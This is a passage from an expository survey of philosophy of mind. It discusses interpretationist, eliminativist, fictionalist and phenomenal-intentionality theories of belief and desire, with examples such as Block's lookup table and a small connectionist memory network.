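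But a centre of gravity doesn't push anything, whereas Ben thinks Ana's belief made her take the umbrella. Dennett answers that discovering a pattern of this kind is discovering a cause. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best way to predict the difference is to ask what passers-by will believe when they see it. This answer is enough if a cause is anything that makes a difference to what happens, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks "because" in Ben's explanation refers to a particular event in Ana's head.

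### Interpreting a stranger

To interpret someone, it helps to know how beliefs and desires fit together with behaviour. Robert Stalnaker gave a joint definition in 1984, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes as a standard statement of dispositionalism, a close relative of interpretationism:

- To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.
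- To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

Ana fits the definition if she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain and that umbrellas keep rain off. She also fits it if she wants to get soaked and believes that umbrellas attract rain, because taking one would then get her what she wants. We can't tell which interpretation is right from her behaviour on a single morning. Watching her for longer would help, but someone could keep adjusting the strange beliefs to suit the strange desire. Stalnaker added a condition about what a belief indicates about the world, so that its causes matter as well as its effects. Other interpretationists rule out the strange interpretation by requiring that an interpretation make the person fairly sensible.

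Donald Davidson called this requirement the principle of charity. He arrived at it by asking how someone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language, which he called radical interpretation. Suppose the speaker says "ka" whenever it rains. Perhaps "ka" means that it is raining, and she believes that it is. Or perhaps "ka" means that the sun is shining, and she wrongly believes this whenever it rains. An interpreter who knew what she believed could work out what she meant, and vice versa, but at the start the interpreter knows neither. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concludes that the interpreter has to work out her meanings and some of her beliefs together. Charity makes this possible by favouring the interpretation on which she is mostly right about what is in front of her. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Davidson says the interpreter should try to find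 her consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts with much more evidence. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, what goes on inside him and how he would have moved in other circumstances. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, and he uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question, not to propose a practical method.

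Lewis proposes six constraints on the answer, and two of them do most to determine what Karl believes and desires. Under his version of charity, the interpreter should take Karl to believe roughly what we would believe if we had had his evidence, even if that evidence was misleading, and to want roughly what we would want in his position. Under the rationalisation principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. Lewis states this in terms of expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that carrying an umbrella reduces Karl's comfort by 1 unit and a soaking reduces it by 10. If he thinks the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 10p, so he should take it whenever p is more than 0.1. If a soaking reduces his comfort by only 2, he should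 take it only when p is more than 0.5. When Karl picks up the umbrella, the interpreter therefore learns something about his belief and desire in combination, and needs charity and the rest of his behaviour to separate them.

The other four constraints are mostly about language. For instance, if a word of Karl's means that a lion is present, he should generally want to say it only when he thinks there is one. Lewis worked out Karl's attitudes first and his language afterwards. He thought that Davidson relied too much on what people say and too little on everything else they do. Lewis's constraints are platitudes of folk psychology, which he also used to define mental words by their causal roles, so he counts as both an interpretationist and a causal-role theorist.

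### Thermostats and chess programs

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. This seems to count far too many things as believers. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it thought it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so the attribution predicts nothing new. A thermostat is harder to exclude, because treating it as believing that the room is warm enough helps someone who knows nothing about its mechanism predict when it will turn off the boiler.

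Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case of belief, and argues that it differs from a person in degree, though enormously. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If someone gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, each addition would leave fewer other jobs that suited it, until it was hard to imagine it working anywhere except in a house that needs heating. Its states would then be about heat and about that house, but belief would not have appeared suddenly at any stage. Chess programs come between the thermostat and people, and Dennett is willing to say that they have beliefs about chess.

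*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes adding a unity condition: attributing a belief or desire must bring together facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food brings them together. The thermostat appears to fail this condition because one simple mechanism explains every occasion on which it closes its switch.

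Millhouse (2021) requires that the interpretation itself be one a short program could compute. With enough ingenuity, someone could match the movements of air molecules in a room to the moves of a chess game, but the instructions for doing so would have to be about as long as the game. The requirement would exclude the air but still admit the thermostat, which is very easy to interpret. The philosopher David Chalmers calls whatever such systems have "quasi-belief" and leaves open whether it is really belief.

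### Block's lookup table

A machine might also behave perfectly without having anything inside it that counts as thought. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle go through them all. They write one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, perhaps based on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, then one to every possible answer to that reply, and so on. The machine just finds its place in the table and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha on any subject, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster.

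He is arguing against the theory that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly. His example also poses a problem for interpretationism about belief, because the best interpretation of the conversation seems to be that the machine has Aunt Bertha's opinions.

Some critics reply that such a machine couldn't exist. By a rough estimate that Block considers, there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, so a conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10^1500 ways, far more than there are particles in the universe. The post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no machine could pass behavioural tests by memorising its answers. Dennett similarly says that a brain could not produce such varied behaviour without a very economical way of representing the world. This makes behaviour excellent evidence about what is inside any real speaker. Block answers that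 the machine need only be possible, because his opponents' claim was about what intelligence is. His answer is fair, and it applies equally to a theory of what belief is.

Another reply is that the table does contain signs of intelligence, but the intelligence is the programmers'. If the machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of it. An interpretationist could say that the pattern in the conversation is real and that the beliefs that explain it belong to the people who wrote the table. Block notes, however, that the same table could conceivably come into existence by chance, without any programmers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues instead that the machine's internal processes, not its linguistic behaviour, show that it lacks intelligence.

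An interpretationist can also concede that internal states matter. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggests that the best interpretation should match beliefs with physical states, and should do so for a whole kind of creature instead of one individual. His example is a faulty pocket calculator. One of its internal states counts as storing a certain number because that state stores the number in other calculators of the same model, even if the faulty one can't use it properly. Block's lookup table seems to have no state that could be its belief about rain, since all that changes inside it is its place in the conversation. This version of interpretationism can therefore deny that the machine has beliefs, which a version that relies on behaviour alone can't do, but it is very close to functionalism.

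### When two interpretations fit equally well

If the best interpretation determines what someone believes, there may be no fact about which of two equally good interpretations is correct. Davidson thought this was harmless. Two interpretations of a person might record the same facts in different ways, just as 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature.

Dennett thinks the conflict can be real. He imagines Jones and Brown again, with rival interpretations of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she thinks but sometimes make different predictions about, for example, whether she will order the steak or the lobster. They are right about equally often, and each treats his own failures as noise. They could even disagree about whether she will take her own life, and Dennett says the outcome wouldn't necessarily show whose interpretation was better overall.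 On his view, if neither can improve his record, there is no further fact about which beliefs are really Ella's.

Lewis accepts some indeterminacy too, for example in the confused desires of a compulsive thief, where every interpretation breaks some constraint. In such cases he would attribute to Karl either the beliefs on which the best interpretations agree or, more daringly, every belief that any of them assigns. But he refuses to believe that two conflicting interpretations could both fit every constraint perfectly, and he admits that this is a matter of faith. If someone proved that two could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

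In practice, rival interpretations that fit equally well are probably rare. Dennett borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions will both make sense of it. A person's life is like a very long message, so Ben is in no danger of finding an equally good interpretation on which Ana has no idea what an umbrella is for. The problem arises with people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory views, but it is not obviously a fault in a theory to say that nothing settles exactly what they believe. This is harder to accept in one's own case. Ella might insist that she knew perfectly well what she thought, but an interpretationist has to treat her statement as one more piece of behaviour to interpret.

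### The interpreter's own beliefs

An interpreter already has beliefs. If Ana's beliefs depended on Ben interpreting her, and Ben's on someone else interpreting him, the explanation would never end. It would also follow that a person alone on an island had no beliefs.

Interpretationists reply that nobody has to do any interpreting. For Lewis, the physical facts and the constraints settle what Karl believes, so the account doesn't need the imaginary interpreter. Dennett similarly requires only that a short description exist. Stalnaker considers the related worry that the theorist who states the constraints in Lewis's theory of content is also a thinker, so the theorist's own words need interpreting. He agrees with Lewis that this doesn't start a regress. An interpretation has to conform to the constraints, but nobody needs to have stated them, and the theorist's thoughts can get their content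 the same way everyone else's do.

This reply helps, but it depends heavily on the constraints. Lewis says that Karl ought to believe what we would believe in his place, and admits that this is only our opinion of what he ought to believe. If "best interpretation" means the one that seems best to creatures who think as we do, the account still relies on thoughts that it hasn't explained. To avoid this, interpretationists need standards of good reasoning and sensible desire that they can state without mentioning what anybody already thinks. Uriah Kriegel instead appeals to an ideal interpreter whose own thoughts get their content from conscious experience.

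## Eliminativism and fictionalism: the words name nothing, or nothing literal

Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs or desires. On their view, Ben correctly predicts that Ana will take the umbrella, but she has no belief about rain and no desire to stay dry.

Eliminativists draw on the history of failed ideas and expect beliefs to be rejected as demons were. People once explained strange behaviour by demons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a demon. We therefore say that demons never existed. By contrast, when physicists found that light is electromagnetic radiation, nobody concluded that light did not exist.

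### Churchland's case against folk psychology

The best-known argument for eliminativism comes from Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He treats folk psychology as a theory and writes out some of its laws. For example, anyone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will also believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. Churchland compares this to the gas law, which links pressure, volume and temperature through arithmetical relations between numbers, much as the folk law links beliefs through logical relations between propositions. If folk psychology is a theory of the same general kind as physics, it can be false in the same way.

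Churchland then argues that folk psychology is doing badly. It explains almost nothing about why people sleep, what mental illness is, why some people are more intelligent than others, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It explains learning especially poorly, because it treats learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, but babies first have to learn how to do that.

The everyday theory of belief and desire has not improved either. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but they no longer do, so the theory now covers less than it did. Churchland thinks that even when we use it to explain other people, we do hardly better than Sophocles did.

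He thinks folk psychology does worst on its fit with other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience together give a single, unfinished account of how human beings work, and beliefs have no place in it. Folk psychology's position reminds him of how alchemy must have looked when chemistry was taking shape. He concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, but says the facts so far support no stronger conclusion.

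The complaints about sleep and Sophocles seem weak, because a theory can leave a great deal out without being false. An account of the tides can be true even though it doesn't explain earthquakes. Defenders also argue that folk psychology has led to productive research in scientific psychology, and that the best explanation of its everyday success is that it is roughly true. Churchland replies that believers in a false theory often overrate its success and overlook its failures. They do, but Ben's predictions are specific, he makes dozens a day, and most could easily have turned out wrong.

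The poor fit with neuroscience is more serious. Functionalists answer that beliefs are defined by what they do, so we shouldn't expect to find them in a description of neurons. Churchland replies that alchemists could have defended their theory in the same way. They explained the properties of metals by spirits, including one called mercury, which supposedly made metals shine and melt when heated. An alchemist who had heard about atoms could have said that "being ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, which anything has if it shines, melts and combines with other substances in the right ways. This defence would protect alchemy, or any other bad theory, from being refuted by a better one.

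The story shows that calling a state functional doesn't defend the theory that describes it, but it doesn't prove that functionalists about belief are in the alchemist's position. On Lewis's account, "belief" names something only if some state comes close to filling the role, and whether any does is an empirical question. Churchland can accept that much. He says the right theory of the mind may well describe abstract functional states, but he expects them to be very little like beliefs.

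Churchland also tried to imagine life without folk psychology. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Even if each fibre carries only one bit a second, together they carry 200 million, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. If engineers could link two people's brains in a similar way, the brains might come to work together as intimately as the halves of one brain do, and the two people might understand each other without using sentences or attributing beliefs. Churchland admits that this is speculation, but offers it to weaken the feeling that we could never give up talk of beliefs.

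### A memory with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, offered something more concrete, a small working model of memory that seems to contain nothing like a belief. They first say what a belief would have to be. On their account, folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, which means that beliefs and desires

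- are functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can be at work while another is idle;
- are semantically interpretable, so that each has a content of its own;
- play a causal role in producing other attitudes and behaviour.

Their examples make this plausible. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at her office. Everyday psychology allows that she went there only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though wanting to send e-mail would have been reason enough.

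Their model, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each of 16 propositions as a string of ones and zeros, eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Ten of the propositions were true and six, such as "Fish have legs", were false. Each connection between units has a weight, and each hidden or output unit has a bias, a number it adds to its input. A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

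If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network's whole memory consists of 68 weights and five biases. No single one of these stores the information that dogs have fur. That proposition switches on eight input units, and each hidden unit adds up the weights on its connections from them. "Dogs have paws" switches on six of the same eight units, and so does "Cats have fur". All 16 propositions also pass through the same four hidden units and the same four connections to the output. Changing a weight to remove the answer about dogs' fur would therefore interfere with the answers about paws and cats as well. Retraining might remove just the one answer, but it would do so by changing many weights slightly.

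Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The differences between A and B are spread throughout the weights, and no particular difference corresponds to the extra proposition. In a conventional model of memory, B would be A with one item added. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about fish eggs played a part when B answered a question about dogs. If human memory works like this, nothing in it is discrete in the way Henry's belief about the keys is supposed to be.

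They defended only this conditional claim. They thought it was too early to say whether human memory works like this, and they called their networks tiny toys.

The main reply is that Ramsey and colleagues were looking at the wrong level of description. A computer may scatter a sentence across its memory so that nobody inspecting the hardware would find it, yet a user can delete that sentence without changing the rest of the document. Similarly, a network's beliefs might be discrete even if they are invisible in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues accept that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics have to show that one is likely.

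Some critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives that proposition. But the pattern disappears when the next proposition arrives, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Others suggested that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so we can't say that one was active while another was not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forster and Saidel later argued that a sophisticated enough analysis can pick out which stored information is causally active. Researchers who probe present-day language models are looking for similar structure in far larger networks. Looking for such structure seems the right way to settle the matter,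 and the difficulty of interpreting individual weights shows very little either way.

Andy Clark tried to do without discrete states. He proposed that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that this gives the wrong result when a person has two sufficient reasons. Suppose Alice wants to go to her office both to see her assistant and to send her e-mail, but only the wish to see her assistant moves her to go. That wish is the cause. Yet she might have gone without it, to send her e-mail, and then by Clark's test the wish would not be a cause.

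### From a false theory to no beliefs

Even if Churchland is right that folk psychology is badly wrong, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. As Ramsey and colleagues point out, Ptolemy was very wrong about the planets, but Copernicus didn't show that they don't exist. Lavoisier, however, did show that there is no phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule that separates the two kinds of case. They suggest asking whether anything in the new theory is similar enough to what the old one described, which they admit is a judgement call.

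Whether "belief" refers to anything depends on how words refer. On the description account, it refers to nothing if our everyday theory of the mind is wrong enough. In its simplest form, however, this account makes eliminativism trivial. Stich points out that every theory probably contains some mistakes. If a few mistakes were enough to leave a theory's terms referring to nothing, hardly anything we now believe in would exist.

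William Lycan prefers the causal account and thinks that "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". He is willing to give up large parts of folk psychology and say that people were wrong about beliefs, without concluding that there are none. Ramsey and colleagues answered that someone could rescue phlogiston in the same way, by identifying it with oxygen. They thought the correct account of reference must be somewhere between the two accounts.

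A year later Stich had decided that there might be no correct account for cases like this. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions about what words refer to in imaginary cases. At best, such a theory describes the unstated assumptions behind those intuitions, and people may have no assumptions about cases far from everyday life. Stich suggests imagining that scientists overturn the claims of a theory you accept, one after another, and asking at each step whether one of its central terms still refers to anything. He reports that most people who try this stop having clear intuitions once the theory is seriously wrong. Eliminativists think folk psychology is seriously wrong. If they are right, their further claim that there are no beliefs may be neither true nor false.

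Stich adds that the answer might not matter even if there were one. People count a mixed collection of links between words and things as reference, and slightly different collections would be just as good. "Believes that it will rain" might refer to nobody but have a very similar relation, which he calls REFERENCE*, to plenty of people. He sees no reason to care about the first fact more than the second.

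The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this sort of scepticism would also make us give up distinctions such as that between causes and non-causes, and that "demon" and "black bile" plainly refer to nothing even though there is no agreed theory of reference. Such clear cases are enough to make eliminativism a meaningful claim. But Stich's argument still has force for the cases in between. If researchers eventually keep half of what people say about beliefs and discard the rest, there may be no further fact about whether beliefs exist.

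### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Many people's first reaction to eliminativism is that nobody could believe it. Critics defend this reaction by arguing that sincerely asserting something expresses a belief, so an eliminativist who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs must have at least one.

Churchland answers with a parallel that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that a vital spirit made things alive. One of them might have argued that nobody can deny the existence of vital spirit, because a person without it would be dead and unable to deny anything. This argument assumes the theory that the denier rejects. Similarly, the principle that assertion requires belief is part of folk psychology, so nobody can use it against a person who thinks folk psychology is false.

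Paul Boghossian gave a version of the objection that is harder to answer. He argued that the reasons for denying that mental states have content apply equally to sentences. The eliminativist then has to call folk psychology false while holding that no sentence is true or false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that an eliminativist can reject the account of meaning that Boghossian relies on. They admit that the eliminativist would then need a new account, which they say makes the view implausible but not incoherent. That seems fair. Biologists who gave up vital spirit could eventually explain what being alive consists in, but eliminativists have no comparable account of what it is to assert something or have evidence for it.

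Lycan rejects eliminativism too, but he calls the self-refutation charge hopeless and relies on an argument modelled on G. E. Moore's. Moore was more certain that he had hands than he was of any philosophical premise used to prove otherwise. Lycan's example is the claim that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. Science could overturn common sense, as it did about the flat earth, but no scientific result by itself implies that nobody has ever wanted a beer. For that, eliminativists need a philosophical premise that links the science to what exists, and Lycan thinks no such premise could be as plausible as the claim about Granny. The trouble Stich found with theories of reference supports Lycan's argument, since a theory of reference is the sort of premise eliminativists need.

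Lynne Rudder Baker, who pressed the self-refutation charge in *Saving Belief* (1987), later attacked the assumption, shared by eliminativists and many of their opponents, that if there are beliefs, they are brain states and so need some kind of confirmation from science. In *Explaining Attitudes* (1995) she defended what she called practical realism, the view that a belief is a state of a whole person, and that whether someone has it depends on what they would do, say and think in various circumstances. Baker would say that looking for Ana's belief in her brain is a mistake, like examining a borrower's brain to find out whether she is in debt.

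If Baker is right about what people mean by "belief", discovering that human memory resembles Network A wouldn't show that people lack beliefs, because Ana would still be disposed to do all the same things. Alice's case is again a difficulty, because facts about what she would have done don't settle which of her two wishes moved her. Baker could accept that sometimes there is no answer. That would be a small correction to folk psychology, and much easier to accept than the claim that Alice didn't want anything.

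### Useful fictions and unreal beliefs

Hardly anyone now defends radical eliminativism, according to *Unreal Beliefs* (Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski 2025), the introduction to a journal issue about Krzysztof Posłajko's book of the same name. Most people who doubt that beliefs are real look for a way to keep talking about them.

Fictionalists treat belief reports as a kind of make-believe. Adam Toon (2025), in *Defending mental fictionalism*, argues that people's concept of the mind is a metaphor. On his view, people project the outer world of speech and writing onto an inner world that doesn't exist. When Ben says that Ana thinks it will rain, he picks out a complex pattern in her behaviour by talking as if she had something like a sentence inside her. Jones, in Sellars's story, also used speech as a model for thought, but unlike Toon, he supposed that something inside people matched the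 model.

Fictionalists and eliminativists agree that the inner states don't exist, but they disagree about what Ben is doing. Eliminativists think he is sincerely mistaken, like a medieval priest who says that someone is possessed. Fictionalists think he isn't speaking literally, like a commentator who says that a striker is on fire. A medical examination of the striker couldn't prove the commentator wrong. Interpretationists such as Dennett agree with Toon that what Ben says picks out a pattern in behaviour, but they think it is literally true if the pattern is there.

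The obvious objection to fictionalism is that people don't seem to be pretending when they talk about beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a hypothetical defence lawyer who tells the court that her client can't have acted on the alleged beliefs and desires, because everybody knows such things are make-believe. A fictionalist might answer that people often use metaphors without noticing, as when they say prices have risen. But "prices have risen" is now a literal truth about prices. If talk of belief is like that, Ben's report is a literal truth about Ana's behaviour, and fictionalism becomes interpretationism.

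Pretending also looks like a mental state, so fictionalists seem to need the kind of thing they deny. Toon calls this the problem of "cognitive collapse" in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, a chapter in a 2022 collection he edited with Tamás Demeter and Ted Parent. He argues that fictionalists can avoid the problem by treating pretence as a social practice governed by norms, and so as a form of behaviour. It isn't clear that this can work, because a child who pretends that a doll is crying and a child who is fooled by a talking doll might behave in much the same way.

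Posłajko holds that beliefs exist but are not real. By this he means that many belief reports are true, although believers in a given thing do not form a natural category. As he explains in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, the members of a natural category share more than the feature that defines it. Predators have much in common besides hunting other animals, but valves have little in common besides being valves. He thinks people who believe the sea is cold are more like valves. Some stay out of the water, while others, who enjoy a cold swim, run straight in. He also compares believers to heads of state, who certainly exist, although there is little of general interest to discover about them.

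On this view, Ben's report is true because Ana is disposed to act and think in the right ways. He is mistaken when he then infers that something stored inside her causes what she does. Most interpretationists see no such mistake in everyday talk, and several of Posłajko's critics say that he reads too much into the word "because". Posłajko admits that this part of his view is tentative. His account of belief also leaves out interpretation, and Curry (2023) argues in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* that without it there is no principled way to say which dispositions make up which belief.

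Posłajko claims that there is little to discover about people who share a belief, and he accepts that this claim can be tested. The painkiller study that Porot and Mandelbaum describe is a difficulty for it, because nobody could have worked out from the meaning of "belief" that believing one is getting a drug would change how well the drug works. He could reply that a few facts of this kind don't make a natural category, but each new fact would make that reply less convincing.

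## Phenomenal intentionality: content begins in conscious experience

Functionalists explain what a belief is about by what the belief does, and interpretationists by the behaviour it makes sense of. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality start with conscious experience. When Ana looks at a red cube, they say, her experience presents a red cube just by having its reddish, cube-like character. It doesn't need a function, a history of contact with cubes, or an interpreter. They hold that Ana's other states, including her beliefs, get whatever content they have from experiences like this one.

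The claim comes in three strengths, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes:

- On the weak version, some states have content simply because of what it is like to be in them. This has too many supporters to list. Charles Siewert and David Chalmers are two, though both have also defended something close to the moderate version.
- On the moderate version, every state with content either has it in this way or derives it at least partly from states that do. Most people who defend the general approach accept this, among them Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Brian Loar, John Searle and Uriah Kriegel.
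- On the strong version, phenomenal content is the only content there is. David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici have defended it.

Kriegel (2013) thinks the strong version was common among Brentano and his followers. As far as Kriegel knows, though, the term "phenomenal intentionality" first appeared in two papers that circulated in the late 1990s, one by Loar and the other by Horgan and Tienson.

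### Seeing a crooked picture

Horgan and Tienson (2002), in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality*, were arguing against a view they call separatism. Separatists think that what a state is like and what it is about are independent. Pains and colour sensations feel like something but aren't about anything, while beliefs and desires are about things but have no feel of their own. Horgan and Tienson reject both halves of this and put forward two theses:

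1. Sensory states, such as colour experiences, itches and smells, have content that is inseparable from their phenomenal character.
2. States such as beliefs and desires, when they are conscious, have phenomenal character that is inseparable from their content.

To support the first, they ask readers to attend to their own experience. Someone who sees a red pen on a table sees the red as belonging to the pen, and sees the pen as lying in front of a chair, in a room with walls. The objects and the space are part of what the experience is like. Even a pain seems to be somewhere in the body, which is why people can feel pain in a limb they have lost.

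They then consider someone who seems to see a picture hanging crooked. The experience is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked. The person could check with a level, or might discover that the "picture" is a hologram. So the experience can be right or wrong about the world, which is a large part of having content.

A separatist could reply that the feel of the experience, like ink on a page, means something only because the brain interprets it. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, describe this position as allowing an experience with a reddish character to represent something as green, but it is hard to imagine what that would be like. Siewert argues that no interpretation is needed, because if things seem to you exactly as they do when something looks X-shaped, then something does look X-shaped to you, and you are right or wrong depending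 on whether something X-shaped is there.

The best-known argument that this content comes from experience alone uses a brain in a vat. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar imagines an isolated brain that is a physical duplicate of his own. In the usual version, a computer gives the brain all the stimulation that a normal brain gets from its body. It seems that being this brain would be just like being Loar. If Loar seems to see a crooked picture, so does the brain. The brain is mistaken about a picture, even though it may never have had contact with one. A theory that explains all content by contact with the world therefore seems to leave something out.

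Loar agrees that what a thought refers to depends on the thinker's surroundings. He says the brain's thoughts only purport to refer, but that this is enough for them to have content. Similarly, Ana and her double have thoughts about different neighbours. These thoughts differ in broad content, which depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, but they have the same narrow content, which any two exact inner duplicates share. Horgan and Tienson think narrow content comes first, because it determines what sort of thing a thought could refer to, and the surroundings then supply the thing, if there is one.

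In *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, Wilson (2003) doubts that everyone can imagine what Loar asks them to. Some philosophers think that seeing is a way of exploring one's surroundings with one's body. They find a bodiless brain that sees a lemon no easier to imagine than a box of air that sees one. Wilson suspects that people's judgements about such cases mostly reflect the theories they already hold. Dreams count somewhat against him, since dreamers have vivid experiences without exploring anything. But dreamers have spent years moving around and looking at things, which Loar's brain may never have done.

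### Does experience explain content, or content experience?

Tracking theorists such as Dretske can accept that experience and content go together, but reverse the explanation. They think Ana's experience has its reddish character *because* it represents something red in a certain way, and that it represents something red because of what her visual system has the job of detecting. Philosophers call this theory of consciousness representationalism, which is different from representationalism about belief. The crooked picture doesn't count against the theory, because both sides expect such an experience to present a crooked picture. The brain in a vat is a harder case for tracking theorists. If it has never had the right connections to the world, they have to say that its experiences differ from Loar's or that it has none.

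Mendelovici and Bourget think colour shows that the tracking theorists have the explanation backwards. The redness people see is vivid, striking and warm. When they look at a tomato, their visual states track something like a disposition to reflect light with a wavelength of around 650 nanometres, which isn't vivid or warm. Two things with different features can't be the same thing, so the experience doesn't represent what it tracks. There is no such mismatch if the content comes from the experience's own character.

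A tracking theorist could reply that redness and the disposition are one property that people know in two ways, just as they can know water without knowing that it is H₂O. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that this could explain why nobody can work out one description from the other, but not why redness and the disposition have different features. The theorist could insist that the disposition is vivid and warm, but Mendelovici and Bourget see no reason to believe this except to save the theory. A better reply may be that "vivid" and "warm" describe people's reactions to the colour and not the colour itself.

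Mendelovici's own view of colour also has a drawback. As Woodward points out in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, it implies that experience represents redness but nothing has ever been red. Both sides must therefore say that people are badly wrong about colour. Tracking theorists think people are wrong about what redness is, while Mendelovici thinks they are wrong to believe that tomatoes are red.

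### Visiting relatives can be boring

Horgan and Tienson's second thesis matters more for folk psychology, because it concerns beliefs and desires. They support it with pairs of cases in which someone hears or thinks the same words with different meanings and, they say, has a different experience each time. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be a remark about going to see one's relatives, or about relatives who come to stay. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sounds like nonsense until you notice that "dog" can be a verb and the sentence is built like "Cats dogs chase catch mice".

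Galen Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom knows the language. Kriegel imagines two languages that use the same sounds, so that speakers of one hear a report of a distant war and speakers of the other hear a bedtime story. Defenders conclude that thought has a phenomenal character of its own, called cognitive phenomenology, that goes beyond images, inner speech and feelings.

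Critics agree that the experiences differ but think imagery and feeling account for the whole difference. Someone might picture a long drive on one reading of the sentence about relatives and suitcases in the hall on the other. The news of a war might make a listener tense.

Defenders have therefore looked for cases with less imagery. Horgan and Tienson describe someone in a workshop who reaches for a tool in a cabinet while deep in a philosophical conversation. They say there is something it is like to think that the tool is in there, even though the person's inner and outer speech is all about philosophy. In another case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Mendelovici, someone wrongly uses "megagon", the word for a million-sided figure, to mean a thousand-sided one. Both figures look like circles, so when this person thinks about the thousand-sided figure and you think about the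 million-sided one, you have the same picture and the same word in mind. If the two experiences differ, imagery can't be the reason. But nobody can compare the two experiences directly, and a critic will say they are the same.

Wilson tried a simpler test on himself. He had the thought that George Bush was president, and noticed sounds and images from one of Bush's speeches, as if on CNN. After a break, he had the same thought again. This time he noticed nothing to do with Bush, only that his coffee was finished. He adds that students who try this report very different results. If every thought with a given content had the same phenomenal character, the two thoughts should have felt the same.

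A defender can reply that different phenomenal characters can produce the same content, so Wilson could have had the same thought with two different experiences. Or they can say that only the images changed, and that Wilson overlooked something fainter that stayed the same. Wilson admits that he might have been wrong about his experience, or even about which thought he was having. The first reply seems better, but it still requires that two thoughts with different contents never have exactly the same character. Otherwise, the character couldn't determine the content. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that nothing Horgan and Tienson say establishes the match between experience and content that their view needs.

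The contrast cases make it plausible that understanding a sentence changes what it is like to hear it. It's a much bigger step to claim that each thought has a phenomenal character detailed enough to determine its content. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality disagree about this. Strawson, Siewert and Pitt think this character is rich enough, while Loar, Bourget and Mendelovici think it is too thin to supply everything people say they think.

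### Rabbits, and rabbit parts

When someone thinks that rabbits have tails, the thought seems obviously to be about rabbits. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of connected rabbit parts. The same light reaches the eye from both, and a person would behave the same way whichever they were thinking about. A Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth might be unable to tell which one people had in mind. Horgan and Tienson say that thinkers themselves can tell, because the experience of thinking about rabbits differs from that of thinking about collections of rabbit parts. Many defenders of phenomenal intentionality conclude that only experience can make content determinate.

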